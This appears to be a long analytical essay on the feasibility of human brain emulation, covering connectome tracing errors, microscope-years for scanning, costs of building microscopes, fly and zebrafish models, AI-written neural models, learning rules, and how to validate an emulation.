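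Splits would do more damage if they were concentrated in one kind of connection. Software is more likely to lose track of long, thin axons, so a map might be accurate within each region but lack many of the links between regions. Brain injuries are also a poor guide to the effects of merges, which add false connections. If software merged an excitatory neuron with an inhibitory one, for example, the model would have a cell that both excites and inhibits its targets.

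Even when neurons are traced correctly, software may miss a synapse, mark one where none exists, or mix up the sending and receiving sides. Lauenburg and colleagues built a tool that lets people review the synapses on a neuron, classify the errors and fix them. A human brain has over 100 trillion synapses, so this work would need to be automated as thoroughly as the tracing.

Researchers could measure an emulation's tolerance for tracing errors with fairly little effort. They could add false merges and splits to a finished fly map, a few at a time, and find out when models built on it stop reproducing the fly's behaviour. The results would help set a target for larger brains and might show that proofreaders could ignore some kinds of error.

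Emulating a particular person would probably require a more accurate map than building a generic emulation. For a generic emulation, researchers could average over several brains, and an error in one would rarely appear in the others. For a particular person, they would have only one brain to map. If a memory depended on a few hundred synapses, a single wrong merge of two neurons could destroy it without making the emulation behave oddly in any other way, and people might not notice until someone asked about that memory.

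## Whether AI can speed up the scanning of a brain

Scanning, unlike tracing, is physical work. Machines have to cut, soak and image every cubic millimetre of the brain, and AI can speed this up only by improving the methods or helping to build more machines.

### What each kind of microscope shows

A scan has to be fine enough to follow a neuron's thinnest branches, which are about 50 nanometres wide, and to show the gap between two cells at a synapse, which is 20 to 30 nanometres wide. Zanichelli and colleagues say that researchers usually aim for voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels, 10 to 20 nanometres across.

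For electron microscopy, researchers soak the fixed tissue in heavy metals such as osmium, which make the membranes stand out. A diamond knife cuts the tissue into slices, which collect on a tape. The images show the shape of every cell in fine detail, but not which receptors (the proteins that respond to incoming signals) a synapse has.

The cutting is also slow. Collins, Huffman and Koene (2025) calculate in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* that 200 automated cutters with wide blades would need more than 11 years to slice a human brain.

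Expansion microscopy needs far fewer cuts. *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* (Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues, 2025) describes LICONN, the first version to let researchers trace all the neurons in a piece of brain with a light microscope. The researchers cut a fixed mouse brain into slices 50 micrometres thick and use chemicals to attach the proteins to a gel. Heat and detergent loosen the tissue, and water swells it about fourfold. They can then add antibodies that mark particular proteins. A second gel holds the tissue open while a third swells it to about 16 times its original size, and a dye that sticks to all proteins makes the cells visible.

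The microscope resolves about 280 nanometres sideways and 730 in depth. Because the tissue has been expanded 16-fold, this corresponds to roughly 20 and 50 nanometres in the original tissue. To test the images, two people traced 37 short stretches of axon without seeing a marker that showed the right path. They made one error in 0.88 millimetres. That is good for a new method, but at that rate the tracing of a long axon would contain many errors.

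LICONN can also distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses by their proteins. It can show gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells, and which electron microscopes usually miss. However, Tavakoli and colleagues labelled only the kind found on astrocytes, which are not neurons.

### How many microscope-years a human brain needs

The 2026 memo with the one-year schedule measures scanning in microscope-years. One microscope-year is the output of one microscope running without pause for a year. LICONN imaged 0.00095 cubic millimetres in 6.5 hours, and a year has 8,766 hours:

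0.00095 mm³ × 8,766 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 1.3 mm³ per microscope-year

1,200,000 mm³ ÷ 1.3 mm³ ≈ 900,000 microscope-years

The memo then supposes that researchers combine LICONN's tissue preparation with a faster microscope, the Allen Institute's ExA-SPIM. This light-sheet microscope lights up one thin plane of tissue at a time and photographs the whole plane at once. It records up to 946 million voxels a second, 56 times LICONN's 17 million, which would bring the total down to about 16,000 microscope-years.

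Both speeds match the original papers, but the voxels are not equivalent. *Expansion-assisted selective plane illumination microscopy for nanoscale imaging of centimeter-scale tissues* (Glaser, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2025) gives ExA-SPIM's resolution as 1.5 micrometres sideways and 3 micrometres in depth. With 16-fold expansion, the resolution would be about 94 and 188 nanometres, which is four to five times too coarse. The memo acknowledges that ExA-SPIM is too coarse as it stands, but LICONN's preparation alone would not fix this. The tissue would have to expand about 75-fold, and Collins and colleagues leave ExA-SPIM out of their comparison because they think even 24-fold expansion would probably not be enough.

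A better lens could solve the problem instead. Lenses that resolve fine detail usually see only a small area, but Glaser and colleagues say this trade-off reflects the limits of design and manufacturing and is "not based on physical law". They measure a lens's capacity as:

G = (π/4) × (FOV × NA)²

FOV is the width of the field of view. NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and a higher NA resolves finer detail. About 90% of commercial lenses for biology have a G below 1 mm². ExA-SPIM has a G of nearly 20 mm² because its makers used a lens that the electronics industry uses to inspect components.

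To record voxels as small as LICONN's with ExA-SPIM's camera, a lens would need a field about 2.7 millimetres wide and LICONN's NA of 1.15. Its G would be about 7 mm². Custom lenses have already reached that G, though the ones Glaser and colleagues describe have a much lower NA. It seems AGI could design such a lens quickly, and testing it would take only one prototype.

Collins and colleagues reach a similar total with different equipment. Their fastest candidate is a light-sheet microscope that uses ultraviolet light to dissolve each layer of gel after imaging it. They calculate that scanning a human brain this way would take about 11,400 microscope-years, assuming the tissue expands 4.5-fold. In the actual experiment the tissue expanded only twofold, and the images were too coarse to reconstruct some dendrites (the branches that receive signals) and synapses.

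| Method | Microscope-years for a human brain | Basis for the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Light-sheet microscopes in Dalrymple's 2023 plan | 6,000,000 | Rough estimate, with elevenfold expansion |
| Electron microscope with 61 beams | 1,050,000 | Achieved on a cubic millimetre of human cortex |
| LICONN | 900,000 | Achieved on a thousandth of a cubic millimetre |
| Electron microscope with 91 beams | 190,000 | Calculated from the top of the expected range |
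| LICONN's preparation at ExA-SPIM's speed | 16,000 | A combination nobody has built |
| Light-sheet microscope that dissolves the gel | 11,400 | Achieved, but with less expansion than a brain map needs |

The gap between the first row and the last has two main causes. The newer microscope covers about 30 times as much expanded tissue per second as Dalrymple assumed. It also works with much less expansion, so there is about one-fifteenth as much tissue to image. These gains came from ordinary engineering, without AGI.

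The four-year mouse scan that the memo describes as finished is a calculation based on the figure for the 91-beam microscope. Zanichelli and colleagues wrote that 20 such microscopes "would take" about four years if they ran around the clock. The largest funded projects aim to scan 10 cubic millimetres, about 2% of a mouse brain.

The calculation may also be optimistic. The 61-beam microscope took 326 days to image its cubic millimetre. After allowing for its smaller voxels and fewer beams, it ran at about half the speed the calculation assumes. Elsewhere in the same report, Zanichelli and colleagues say a five-year mouse scan would need 40 to 50 microscopes. That is 200 to 250 microscope-years, compared with 80 in the first calculation.

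### What more machines can and can't shorten

The time a scan takes is roughly:

T = P + R × W/N

P is the time before the first prepared tissue reaches a microscope, W is the number of microscope-years needed for one pass over the brain, R is the number of passes, and N is the number of microscopes. If P is six weeks, W is 16,000 and R is 1, the scan takes about 13 months with 16,000 microscopes and a little over four months with 64,000. With 256,000, it would still take about two months, because P makes up most of that time.

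P is hard to reduce because chemicals have to soak into the tissue, and the time this takes rises roughly with the square of the tissue's thickness. When Tavakoli and colleagues tried slices 300 micrometres thick, they used some chemicals at ten times the concentration and heated the tissue for four hours, up from 100 minutes. Cutting thinner slices speeds up soaking but creates more cut edges, where a thin axon can get lost. AI could suggest better recipes, but someone would have to test each one on real tissue.

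Cutting is another unsolved step. A human brain expanded 24-fold would be more than 3.5 metres long, and Collins and colleagues say nobody has a reliable way to section such large samples, either before or after expansion. Tavakoli and colleagues partly solved this by imaging the top of a gel, slicing off most of the part they had imaged, and repeating this 12 times. Each set of images overlapped the next, so no tissue was lost between them, but the combined images covered a depth of only 205 micrometres.

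The memo estimates that preparing the tissue for a one-year scan would take 1,000 to 2,000 workers or the equivalent in robots. A three-month scan would need four times as many. These figures assume that laboratories can process blocks a millimetre thick, more than three times as thick as any slice in the LICONN paper.

The appendix behind them also contains two errors. It allows 6.5 hours to image a cubic millimetre, but LICONN took that long to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. It also gives the width of a one-millimetre block expanded 16-fold as 16 centimetres instead of 1.6, which makes the volume of gel a thousand times too large. A whole expanded brain would fill about five cubic metres. Neither error changes the figure of 16,000 microscope-years.

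Data would be a smaller problem than tissue. Scanning a human brain at 10-nanometre resolution would produce about a zettabyte (10²¹ bytes). If 16,000 microscopes shared the work over a year, each would produce about two gigabytes a second. Glaser and colleagues' system already sends more than 100 terabytes a day to storage, which is over half that rate. At $11 a terabyte, the 2023 disk price that Collins and colleagues use, storing a zettabyte would cost $11 billion. But one program has compressed electron microscope images by up to 128 times without making neurons much harder to trace. If that much compression worked for a whole-brain scan, storage would cost less than $100 million.

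### How fast an economy with AGI could build the microscopes

The memo's main text prices an ExA-SPIM microscope at $175,000 to $250,000, so 16,000 would cost roughly $3 billion to $4 billion. Its appendix budgets only $0.8 billion to $1.6 billion for components, or $50,000 to $100,000 per microscope.

Mass production might explain the difference. A participant in the 2023 discussion *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* assumed that the price would fall by 20% each time the total number built doubled. Going from 500 microscopes to 16,000 takes five doublings, which would cut the price by about two-thirds, to between $57,000 and $82,000.

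Building them quickly could be harder than paying for them, since factories now make only a few hundred comparable instruments a year. Each new microscope can start work as soon as it is finished, so the scan doesn't have to wait for the last one. If output starts at r microscopes a year and grows at a rate g, then after t years the microscopes have together completed this many microscope-years:

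M = r × (e^(gt) − 1 − gt) ÷ g²

The table shows how long it takes for M to reach 16,000, assuming that prepared tissue is always ready.

| Output doubles every | Starting at 400 a year | Starting at 4,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4.5 years | 2.1 years |
| 6 months | 3.2 years | 1.7 years |
| 3 months | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |

The second column may be closer to what AGI could manage. ExA-SPIM's lens and camera already come from large manufacturers, so production doesn't have to start from the small microscope industry. AGI could also redesign the rest of the instrument around mass-produced parts. Multi-beam electron microscopes would be a much worse choice, since the 61-beam model cost about $4 million.

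To finish the scan within a year of AGI at a steady rate of production, factories would have to make 32,000 microscopes a year from the first day. That might be possible if governments or companies converted factories in advance, or if AGI came with capable robots. Otherwise, making the microscopes would probably delay the scan past that year, even if researchers already knew exactly what to scan.

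### The risk of scanning the wrong things

If Dalrymple is right about membrane proteins, a scan may have to measure the density of each of dozens of kinds along every neuron. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung has suggested that the human brain may have only a few hundred types of cell, each identifiable by its shape and behaving much the same at all its synapses, which would make scanning easier. Dalrymple thought this unlikely because he expected memories to depend on the number of receptors at individual synapses.

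If researchers do need the proteins, R in the formula goes up. If they have to label 36 proteins and can distinguish four at a time, they need nine rounds of staining and imaging, and a full-resolution scan would take 144,000 microscope-years. The microscope that dissolves each layer couldn't do this, because it would leave no tissue to stain again.

However, the extra rounds might not need full resolution. Synapses are 200 to 800 nanometres wide, so once one fine scan has shown where they are, a coarser image could show how brightly each one glows. With voxels three times as wide, each round would need only 1/27 as many, so eight rounds would add about 30% to the work. Coarse images would be less useful for proteins along the thinnest axons, which lie too close together to separate at that resolution.

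Repeated staining has also worked better than Dalrymple feared, at least in small samples. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment that showed more than 20 proteins in the same piece of mouse brain, with the rounds of staining aligned to within about 25 to 39 nanometres. Nobody has done this on a whole brain.

AI could save more work by predicting proteins from structure. Tavakoli and colleagues trained neural networks on images in which they had labelled two proteins, one from each side of an excitatory synapse. The networks then predicted where both proteins were in unlabelled tissue. Synapses found this way scored 0.92 against people's annotations, where 1 is a perfect match. If similar predictions worked for every important protein, researchers could do the eight extra rounds on perhaps 1% of the brain, which would add only 8% to the imaging even at full resolution.

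These two proteins were an easy case, because they mark structures that are already visible in the images. Tavakoli and colleagues didn't try to predict inhibitory synapses, which are harder to see. The networks predicted where the proteins were, but an emulation may require the number of receptors of each kind at a synapse. If two synapses look the same in the images but contain different receptors, no AI, however intelligent, could use those images to tell them apart.

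### Whether X-rays could be much faster

X-rays pass through thick tissue, so they can image a block of it in three dimensions without thin slicing. Logan Collins, a biomedical engineer at Washington University in St. Louis and the 2025 comparison's lead author, has proposed combining X-rays with expansion. According to the Foresight Institute's *Mapping the Human Brain with Expansion X-ray Microscopy* (2023), he estimated that a single synchrotron station designed for this could image a human brain in about a year.

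Dalrymple's figure for the same job was about 3,000 station-years. Part of the difference is that Collins assumed fourfold expansion, which gives 75-nanometre voxels. Dalrymple thought this resolution was enough for a rough connectome but too coarse to measure synapses, so he assumed elevenfold expansion, which means imaging about 21 times as much material. The remaining factor of almost 150 comes mostly from a disagreement about how much faster the X-ray stations could become.

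Collins later revised the proposal to elevenfold expansion and 27-nanometre voxels, with the scan still taking a year. Those voxels are coarser than the 18-nanometre limit given in the 2025 comparison for tracing with cube-shaped voxels. A single station doing all the work would have to record about two trillion voxels a second, roughly 2,000 times as many as ExA-SPIM, and would need better detectors.

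Actual results are much more modest. *New Imaging Pipeline Captures Synapse to Whole Brain on One Sample* describes a scan of an entire mouse brain that took about six hours at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, but at a resolution of one micrometre. Other researchers have resolved single synapses with X-rays, in much smaller samples. Expanded tissue is especially difficult to image because it is mostly water and so gives little contrast. Collins (2026), in *A First Step for Expansion X-Ray Microscopy*, reports enough contrast to reveal cell bodies, which are hundreds of times larger than the details a connectome needs.

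Some of these obstacles are engineering problems that AGI might solve. Radiation damage is more fundamental, because finer images need a higher dose of X-rays, which eventually destroys the structure. Zanichelli and colleagues put the theoretical limit at about 10 nanometres in frozen tissue. That would be fine enough, so physics doesn't rule the method out.

### Scanning a living brain and nanoscale devices

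A scan that left the person alive would appeal to anyone who wanted to be uploaded, but no existing method comes close to scanning a whole living brain in enough detail. *The Connectome 2.0 Scanner Captures the Brain in Unprecedented Detail* (Esty, 2026) describes an MRI machine that shows the paths axons follow through a living brain, but it can't trace individual neurons and their synapses. The best light microscopes can image living tissue to a depth of about 1.3 millimetres before the light scatters too much. Ultrasound goes deeper, but its resolution is currently only about 100 micrometres. Higher frequencies might improve that to 15 micrometres, which is still about a thousand times too coarse in every direction, and the tissue would absorb much more of the sound.

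Light scattering and sound absorption are well understood, and even a better-designed scanner would have to deal with both. A weaker argument in the memo is that no known channel could carry petabytes out of a living brain without damaging it. Three petabytes over a year is about 95 megabytes a second, which a fast home internet connection can handle. It would be harder to get a sensor close enough to every synapse, and the synapses would change during the scan.

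"Neural dust" would put the sensors inside the brain, as tiny implants that are powered by ultrasound and transmit nearby electrical activity by changing how they reflect the ultrasound. Researchers have tested them in the nerves and muscles of rodents. The smallest proposed implant is 50 micrometres across. That is about nine times the volume of a human brain divided by its number of neurons, so the brain could not hold one for each neuron. One for every thousand neurons would take up about 1% of the brain, but would record only a sample of its activity and none of its wiring.

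Much smaller machines could in principle do better. In the 2023 discussion, Sandberg imagined a chip covered in sensors that would take a preserved brain apart layer by layer and identify the molecules as it went. He said this isn't feasible now and doubted that engineers could design the chip in advance, because it would face too many unforeseen situations. The memo's author doubts that superintelligence would find a fundamentally better method than slicing and imaging, but admits to not having looked hard. Such a machine isn't known to break any law of physics, but nobody has a design for one, so there is no basis for saying how soon after AGI it could exist.

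## Whether AI can work out how neurons respond and change

Even a perfect scan would capture a brain at only one moment. To run a model, researchers also need equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs and rules for how neurons and synapses change with experience. AI already helps with the fast responses but has done much less for the slow changes, mainly because there is very little data about them.

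### Fast responses and slow changes

The 2026 memo with the one-year schedule sorts these processes by how long they take:

| Process | Time scale | What researchers have |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron responds to its inputs | Milliseconds to seconds | Equations that have held up for decades |
| A synapse briefly strengthens or weakens with use | Hundreds of milliseconds to seconds | Standard equations |
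| A synapse changes strength for longer | Minutes to hours | Rules that fit particular laboratory experiments |
| Synapses form and disappear | Days to weeks | Only partial descriptions |

Neuron models cover processes lasting up to a few seconds, and update rules cover the slower ones. For the fast processes, the main open question is how much detail an emulation needs. Dividing each neuron into compartments takes roughly 100 times as much computing as treating it as a single point, and might also require a more detailed scan. Researchers can test this in flies, whose complete wiring they already have, by checking how much the extra detail improves a model's predictions.

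A model without rules for updating its connections can't learn. In a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the effect of one input on the voltage shrinks as e^(−t/τ). If τ is 20 milliseconds, almost nothing remains after a second. Signals that circulate in loops of neurons can hold a phone number for longer, but once they die away, the network is the same as it was before it received the number.

The memo's author thinks the update rules will have to be accurate, because small chemical changes can have large effects on memory and personality. Benzodiazepines (a class of sedative) and lack of sleep both make it harder to form memories. By contrast, the fast responses seem robust to the author, because people who have lost brain tissue are resilient. An emulation with slightly wrong update rules might therefore talk sensibly at first, then gradually change like someone on a long course of a drug.

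The evidence for this contrast is weaker than it looks. Benzodiazepines strengthen a fast inhibitory signal, so their effect on memory begins with a fast response. General anaesthetics also act largely on fast signals, and they can make a person unconscious in under a minute. Errors in the equations for fast responses could therefore do just as much harm, but researchers would notice them much sooner.

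### What worm and fly models can do

The most advanced worm model is BAAIWorm, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. It connects model neurons to a simulated body and environment and reproduces basic movements. It can't learn because its synapse strengths are fixed, and it doesn't represent any individual worm. Its makers also had to guess many of the model's values because recordings cover at most about half of the worm's neurons.

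Models of the fruit fly have been more informative. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley built a model of the whole fly brain from about 140,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and roughly 50 million connections. The group used software predictions of which chemical each neuron releases to decide whether its synapses excite or inhibit. They then activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons. According to Schons, the resulting firing rates and rhythms were reasonably close to those in real flies, and the model reproduced one feeding action and one grooming action.

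That is a good result for such simple neurons, and it suggests that the wiring contains much of the information needed for these reflexes. It provides little evidence about the rest of the fly's behaviour. A hungry fly responds to sugar differently from a well-fed one, but the model does not represent hunger.

Another group used AI training to model the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. They took the wiring of 64 cell types from the connectome, then adjusted the unknown values until the network could perform a visual task. They didn't fit the model to recordings of neurons, yet its predictions matched those from dozens of experiments, according to *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*. This is some of the best evidence that researchers can infer what neurons do from how they connect. But the group knew what the circuit was for, and nobody could describe the task of most human brain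 circuits so precisely.

In March 2026 Eon Systems connected both fly models to NeuroMechFly, a simulated body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program turns events such as a leg touching sugar into activity in the matching sensory neurons. It then runs the brain model, reads a few of the neurons that carry commands to the body, and moves the body accordingly. For example, the neuron types DNa01 and DNa02 control steering, and another type controls forward speed. A real fly has more than 1,000 of these command neurons. Eon's staff set by hand how strongly each one they used affects the body. The company admits that the visual activity in its video was "decorative" because it had little influence on what the simulated fly did.

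Critics objected mainly that the body's software could already walk and groom. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's commands into leg movements, and Eon's model includes none of them. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out that the video would look much the same if the brain model were replaced by a short script that made the fly groom when dusty, feed when it touched sugar and otherwise walk forward.

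Two weeks after Eon's announcement, a University of Washington group backed up this criticism with an experiment, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), they connected a fixed network based on the worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly body through a second network that could learn. Although worms have no legs, the system learned to walk when they rewarded it for moving like a real fly.

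All the learning happened in the added network. The group suggested that random wiring would have worked as well as the worm's, but peer reviewers noted that the group hadn't tested this. One reviewer added that worms crawl rhythmically, so the worm's circuits might have supplied a rhythm that helped with walking.

Lifelike movement is weak evidence that a brain model is right, because a simulated fly body can also move realistically without one. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a simulated fly that walks, flies and steers by sight. It is controlled by an ordinary artificial neural network trained to copy the movements of real flies.

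### AI systems that write brain models

The zebrafish larva offers a better test because researchers can compare a model with activity across most of the brain. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) turned a recording of this activity into a public forecasting benchmark. The recording covers 71,721 neurons over two hours, during which a fish with its head held still experienced nine visual conditions. The microscope took one image of the brain about every 0.9 seconds. A model receives either the last 4 images or the last 256 and must predict the next 32, or about half a minute of activity.

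Most of the first models beat a simple forecast that each neuron would stay at its recent average. They did less well against a second simple forecast, that each neuron would respond as it usually had to the same stimulus. Given only 4 images, 53 of 120 training runs beat this second forecast when predicting half a minute ahead.

With 256 images, a model that treated every neuron separately did about as well as models that could use the whole brain. Neurons drive one another, so information about other neurons should help. The researchers think their models may have used that information poorly. It may also have helped little because neurons exchange signals within milliseconds, and images 0.9 seconds apart miss most of that exchange.

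AI can now write such models. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system in which a language model writes a program, gets a score for it and then rewrites it. A search procedure selects which versions to develop further, and returns to an earlier one when a series of changes stops helping. ZAPBench was one of the test tasks, and the researchers rate the zebrafish software the system produced as expert-level. The same system wrote 14 models that forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions better than the combined forecast the US government relies on.

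The system works on tasks where a computer can calculate the score. Once a recording exists, the system can try hundreds of models without further experiments on fish. But the score measures how well a model predicts activity, and an emulation also has to reproduce the causes of that activity.

In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) tested whether programs found this way do both. Nobody knows the true mechanism in a real fish, so they used a simulated zebrafish whose circuit they knew completely. It swims to keep up with moving stripes. They showed it four patterns of motion and recorded 36 units of its circuit a thousand times a second. The AI system could use three of the patterns to develop its models, and the researchers kept the fourth for a final test.

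The best AI-written program predicted the familiar patterns better than any standard forecasting method. But it did badly on the new pattern, and its connections didn't match the real ones. The researchers then repeated the search with a list of which units were connected. The list didn't include the connections' strength or whether they were excitatory or inhibitory. The resulting model did well on the new pattern, and its connections closely matched the real ones in sign and strength.

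They also scored the true circuit as if it were one of the models. Without input representing what the fish was seeing, the circuit's activity died away, so it scored worse than the forecast that nothing would change. Researchers who ranked models by such a test might reject the correct one.

These results are encouraging for emulation because a connectome supplies the kind of wiring list that made the difference. But the test was easy, because the circuit was tiny and the researchers had a noiseless recording of every unit and an error-free wiring list. The zebrafish in ZAPBench will allow a much harder test once proofreaders finish its connectome.

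Research on mammals is further behind. Entrants in the Sensorium competition predict activity in a mouse's visual cortex from the videos the mouse was watching, but the data covers less than 0.1% of the neurons in that mouse's brain. Most of the signals that reach the recorded neurons come from unrecorded cells.

For detailed neuron models, the most useful advance has been finding the unknown values automatically. Automatic differentiation, the method that AI companies use to train their models, calculates how every value affects the model's error at once, using about as much computation as a few runs of the model. Testing one value at a time would take 10,000 runs before each adjustment for a neuron with 10,000 values. Zanichelli and colleagues note that new brain simulation software supports automatic differentiation. The method makes fitting much faster, but it can't supply information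 that the recordings lack.

### Why many models fit the same recording

Suppose a neuron receives signals from two others, A and B:

input = w_A · s_A + w_B · s_B

If A and B always fire together in the recording, researchers can work out only the sum of w_A and w_B. Strengths of 0.5 and 0.5 fit perfectly, but so do 0.9 and 0.1, or 2 and −1, which would make B inhibitory. These models make different predictions only when one neuron fires without the other, so neither a longer recording of the same behaviour nor a more intelligent analyst can tell them apart.

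To tell the models apart, researchers have to switch A on or off and watch what happens. They can do this with optogenetics, which uses an added gene to make chosen neurons respond to light. Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to do this systematically to build an "effectome", a map of how strongly each neuron influences the others. The 71,721 neurons in ZAPBench could have about five billion such influences. A connectome rules out most of the direct influences, which is probably why the wiring list helped so much with the simulated fish.

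AGI could choose the experiments that best distinguish between the remaining models, and it could direct thousands of these experiments in worms and fish. But nobody could add light-sensitive genes throughout a person's brain and switch neurons on and off one by one, so a human emulation would have to rely on rules researchers had learned from animals and lab-grown human neurons.

### What it would cost to learn the update rules

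The memo describes three ways to learn how neurons change. One is to infer the rules from coarse measurements of living brains, where each measurement averages over thousands or millions of neurons. The author is very sceptical of this approach because many different rules could produce the same measurements. The other two are to measure single neurons in the laboratory and to simulate the molecules inside a synapse.

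For each laboratory measurement, researchers have to grow a neuron, stimulate it, fix it and measure its molecules. At large scale this would cost about $30 to $100 per neuron, and each microscope could process about 17,000 neurons a year. The memo's appendix gives rough costs for a campaign of about a year:

| Measurements | Microscopes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | About $5 million |
| 1 million | 60 | About $100 million |
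| 10 million | 600 | $500 million to $1 billion |
| 100 million | 6,000 | $5 billion to $10 billion |
| 10 billion | 600,000 | $500 billion to $1 trillion |

Nobody knows which row applies, because nobody knows how much the effect of each influence on a neuron depends on the others. Suppose ten things, such as stress hormones or recent sleep, affect how a synapse changes, and each is either present or absent. If their effects are separate, 11 measurements per type of neuron are enough, one with none of them present and one for each. If every combination has a different effect, it takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024. For 1,000 types of neuron, the total is 11,000 in the first case and about a million in the second. With 17 influences instead of ten, the second total would be about 131 million.

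Real biology probably lies somewhere between these extremes. AI could help a great deal by identifying early which combinations matter and skipping the rest, but it would need a fair number of measurements before it could find any pattern.

Neurons take one to three months to mature, but this need not delay every round of experiments. A laboratory that started a new batch each week would have mature neurons every week after the first wait. Researchers would have to wait again only if they needed a new type of neuron or had to alter its genes. An experiment must also last as long as the change it studies, so observing how synapses form over three weeks takes three weeks.

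Simulation avoids these waits but currently takes a lot of computing time. One published simulation followed about 1,000 molecules in a dendritic spine, the tiny bump on a dendrite where a synapse sits. Simulating ten seconds of biological time took about 2,400 hours on a single processor core. To study learning, a simulation would have to cover a period 100 to 1,000 times longer and include 10 to 100 times as much chemistry.

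According to the memo, one such simulated measurement would cost $20,000 to $2 million, which is 1,000 to 10,000 times the cost of a laboratory measurement. Dividing the memo's figures gives a wider range, from 200 to about 67,000 times. These costs assume that someone adapts the software to run on GPUs. Running it on ordinary processors would cost 10 to 100 times more.

A simulation yields more information than a laboratory measurement, because it tracks every molecule at every moment, while a measurement gives a single snapshot. The author guesses that 10 to 100 times fewer simulations than measurements would be needed. In the best case, 10,000 simulations costing $200 million would replace a million laboratory measurements costing $100 million. In the worst case, the simulations would cost $200 billion.

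AI has more room to reduce the computation that simulations need than the expense of laboratory work. It can cut the number of measurements, but growing and staining a neuron will always cost something. In simulations, it can also find shortcuts, such as treating thousands of similar molecules as an average. If the rules for how neurons respond and change depend on only a few of these averages, simulations could need far less computation. Laboratories would still have to measure how fast the molecules react and check the results against real synapses, so simulation can't fully replace growing neurons.

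Researchers might have to do most of this work only once, because the author expects people's wiring to differ much more than their update rules. One exception is that a common variation in one enzyme measurably affects how people think, so emulating a particular person might also require their genome.

### Whether researchers must first understand the brain

Dalrymple's plan would turn a scan into a working model without anyone needing to know what each circuit is for. The economist Robin Hanson has defended the same approach. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain works, thinks it will probably fail.

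In one of his examples, certain neurons deep in a mother's brain fire together every few minutes while her baby suckles, releasing a pulse of the hormone oxytocin that makes the milk flow. This is easy to describe, but researchers took decades to build a model in which the pulses arise from the properties of single neurons. The model that succeeded, in 2008, had chemicals coming out of the dendrites, which normally receive signals. The researchers managed this partly because they knew what the model had to produce. For most circuits in an emulated brain, nobody would know what the model should produce, so nobody could tell that something was missing.

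Byrnes also describes how animals learn to avoid a new taste if they get sick a few hours after it, but not if they get sick within minutes or after several days. This seems to involve chemical changes that begin in certain neurons 15 to 30 minutes after the taste and last for up to eight hours. Anyone who assumed that a neuron's behaviour depends only on what happened in the last few seconds would find the data baffling.

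He suspects that the brain contains many such oddities. Some neurons store information by changing which genes are active, and some receptors set off chains of reactions that can affect almost anything in the cell. So measuring all the components might take at least as much work as understanding all the circuits. He thinks there are at most a few thousand circuits, because the human genome has only about 20,000 protein-coding genes and they have to build the rest of the body too.

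The fly models give each side some support. The feeding model's makers got it to work without explaining how the circuit computes, though they knew from real flies what a correct response looked like. Building the vision model depended on knowing the circuit's task. Byrnes also concedes that the failure to emulate the worm isn't decisive, since Dalrymple worked on the worm himself and remained hopeful about emulating people.

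Some people who want uploads would skip modeling neurons and instead record everything a mouse senses and does, train a network to behave the same way, and later use brain scans to adapt such networks to individuals. This could produce a very good imitation without anyone identifying a single receptor. But like a language model trained on a diary, the imitation might be wrong about anything the recordings didn't include.

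On the question of the lag, the best reply to Byrnes is that AGI could work out how the brain works. He expects that uploads, if they ever come, will come from understanding the brain, but he was considering whether people could build emulations before AGI. If there are 1,000 circuits and each takes six months to work out, enough laboratories working in parallel could finish them all in six months. The work would take far longer if researchers had to understand some circuits before others.

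In either case, researchers need a connectome first, and Byrnes is keen for them to get one.

### How anyone could tell that an emulation is right

After Eon's announcement, Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* called for agreed measures of success for each goal in brain emulation. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* sets the high standard that an uploaded fly should respond to new situations as the original would have, and that experiments on it should give results that hold for real flies.

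Researchers could check for signals that they didn't build in. A real fly's brain, for example, contains a patch of activity that tracks which way the fly is facing. If the same patch appeared in an emulation that nobody had fitted to produce it, that would be much better evidence than the emulation's ability to make a body walk. Researchers could also teach some animals a task before scanning them, then test whether only the emulations of those animals can perform it.

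A good test also compares the model with one that ought to fail. The reviewers of *The digital sphinx* suggested shuffling the connectome or replacing it with random connections. If the model performs just as well afterwards, the wiring wasn't responsible for its performance. When AI builds the models, researchers should also keep some tests hidden from it, because a search that keeps whatever scores best can easily produce a model that passes the known tests for the wrong reasons.

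Slow errors are the hardest to catch. Suppose an emulated mouse gradually becomes more anxious, and let d be the daily change as a fraction of its normal day-to-day variation. If researchers measure anxiety once a day, the number of days they need to detect the trend with reasonable confidence is roughly:

n = (6.9 / d)^(2/3)

If d is 1%, they need about 78 days, and if it is 0.1%, about a year. Averaging the results of 100 copies would reduce the random variation tenfold, so they could detect the 0.1% drift in 78 days too, or in 16 days if the copies ran at five times natural speed. They would still need to know how much real mice change over the same period, but they could collect those observations years in advance.

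These methods work less well for a particular person. The scan destroys the brain, so researchers can't repeat it or ask the original whether the copy seems right. They can compare the copy only with records made before the scan, such as a record of how the person reasons or a sealed list of memories the person never told anyone. A list like that could confirm that many memories survived, but if the copy became irritable after a year, it couldn't show whether the original would have become just as irritable.

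## Whether emulations could compete with AI as workers

Anyone who could emulate a skilled worker could run thousands of copies of that worker. This was long a leading argument that brain emulation would transform the economy. The strength of that argument now depends on how the cost of running an emulation would compare with the price of using AI for the same work.

### An economy of copied workers

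In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson predicts that brain emulations, which he calls "ems", will become cheap within perhaps a century and then displace people in most jobs. An employer could train one em and copy it a million times. He thinks the world economy might then double every few weeks.

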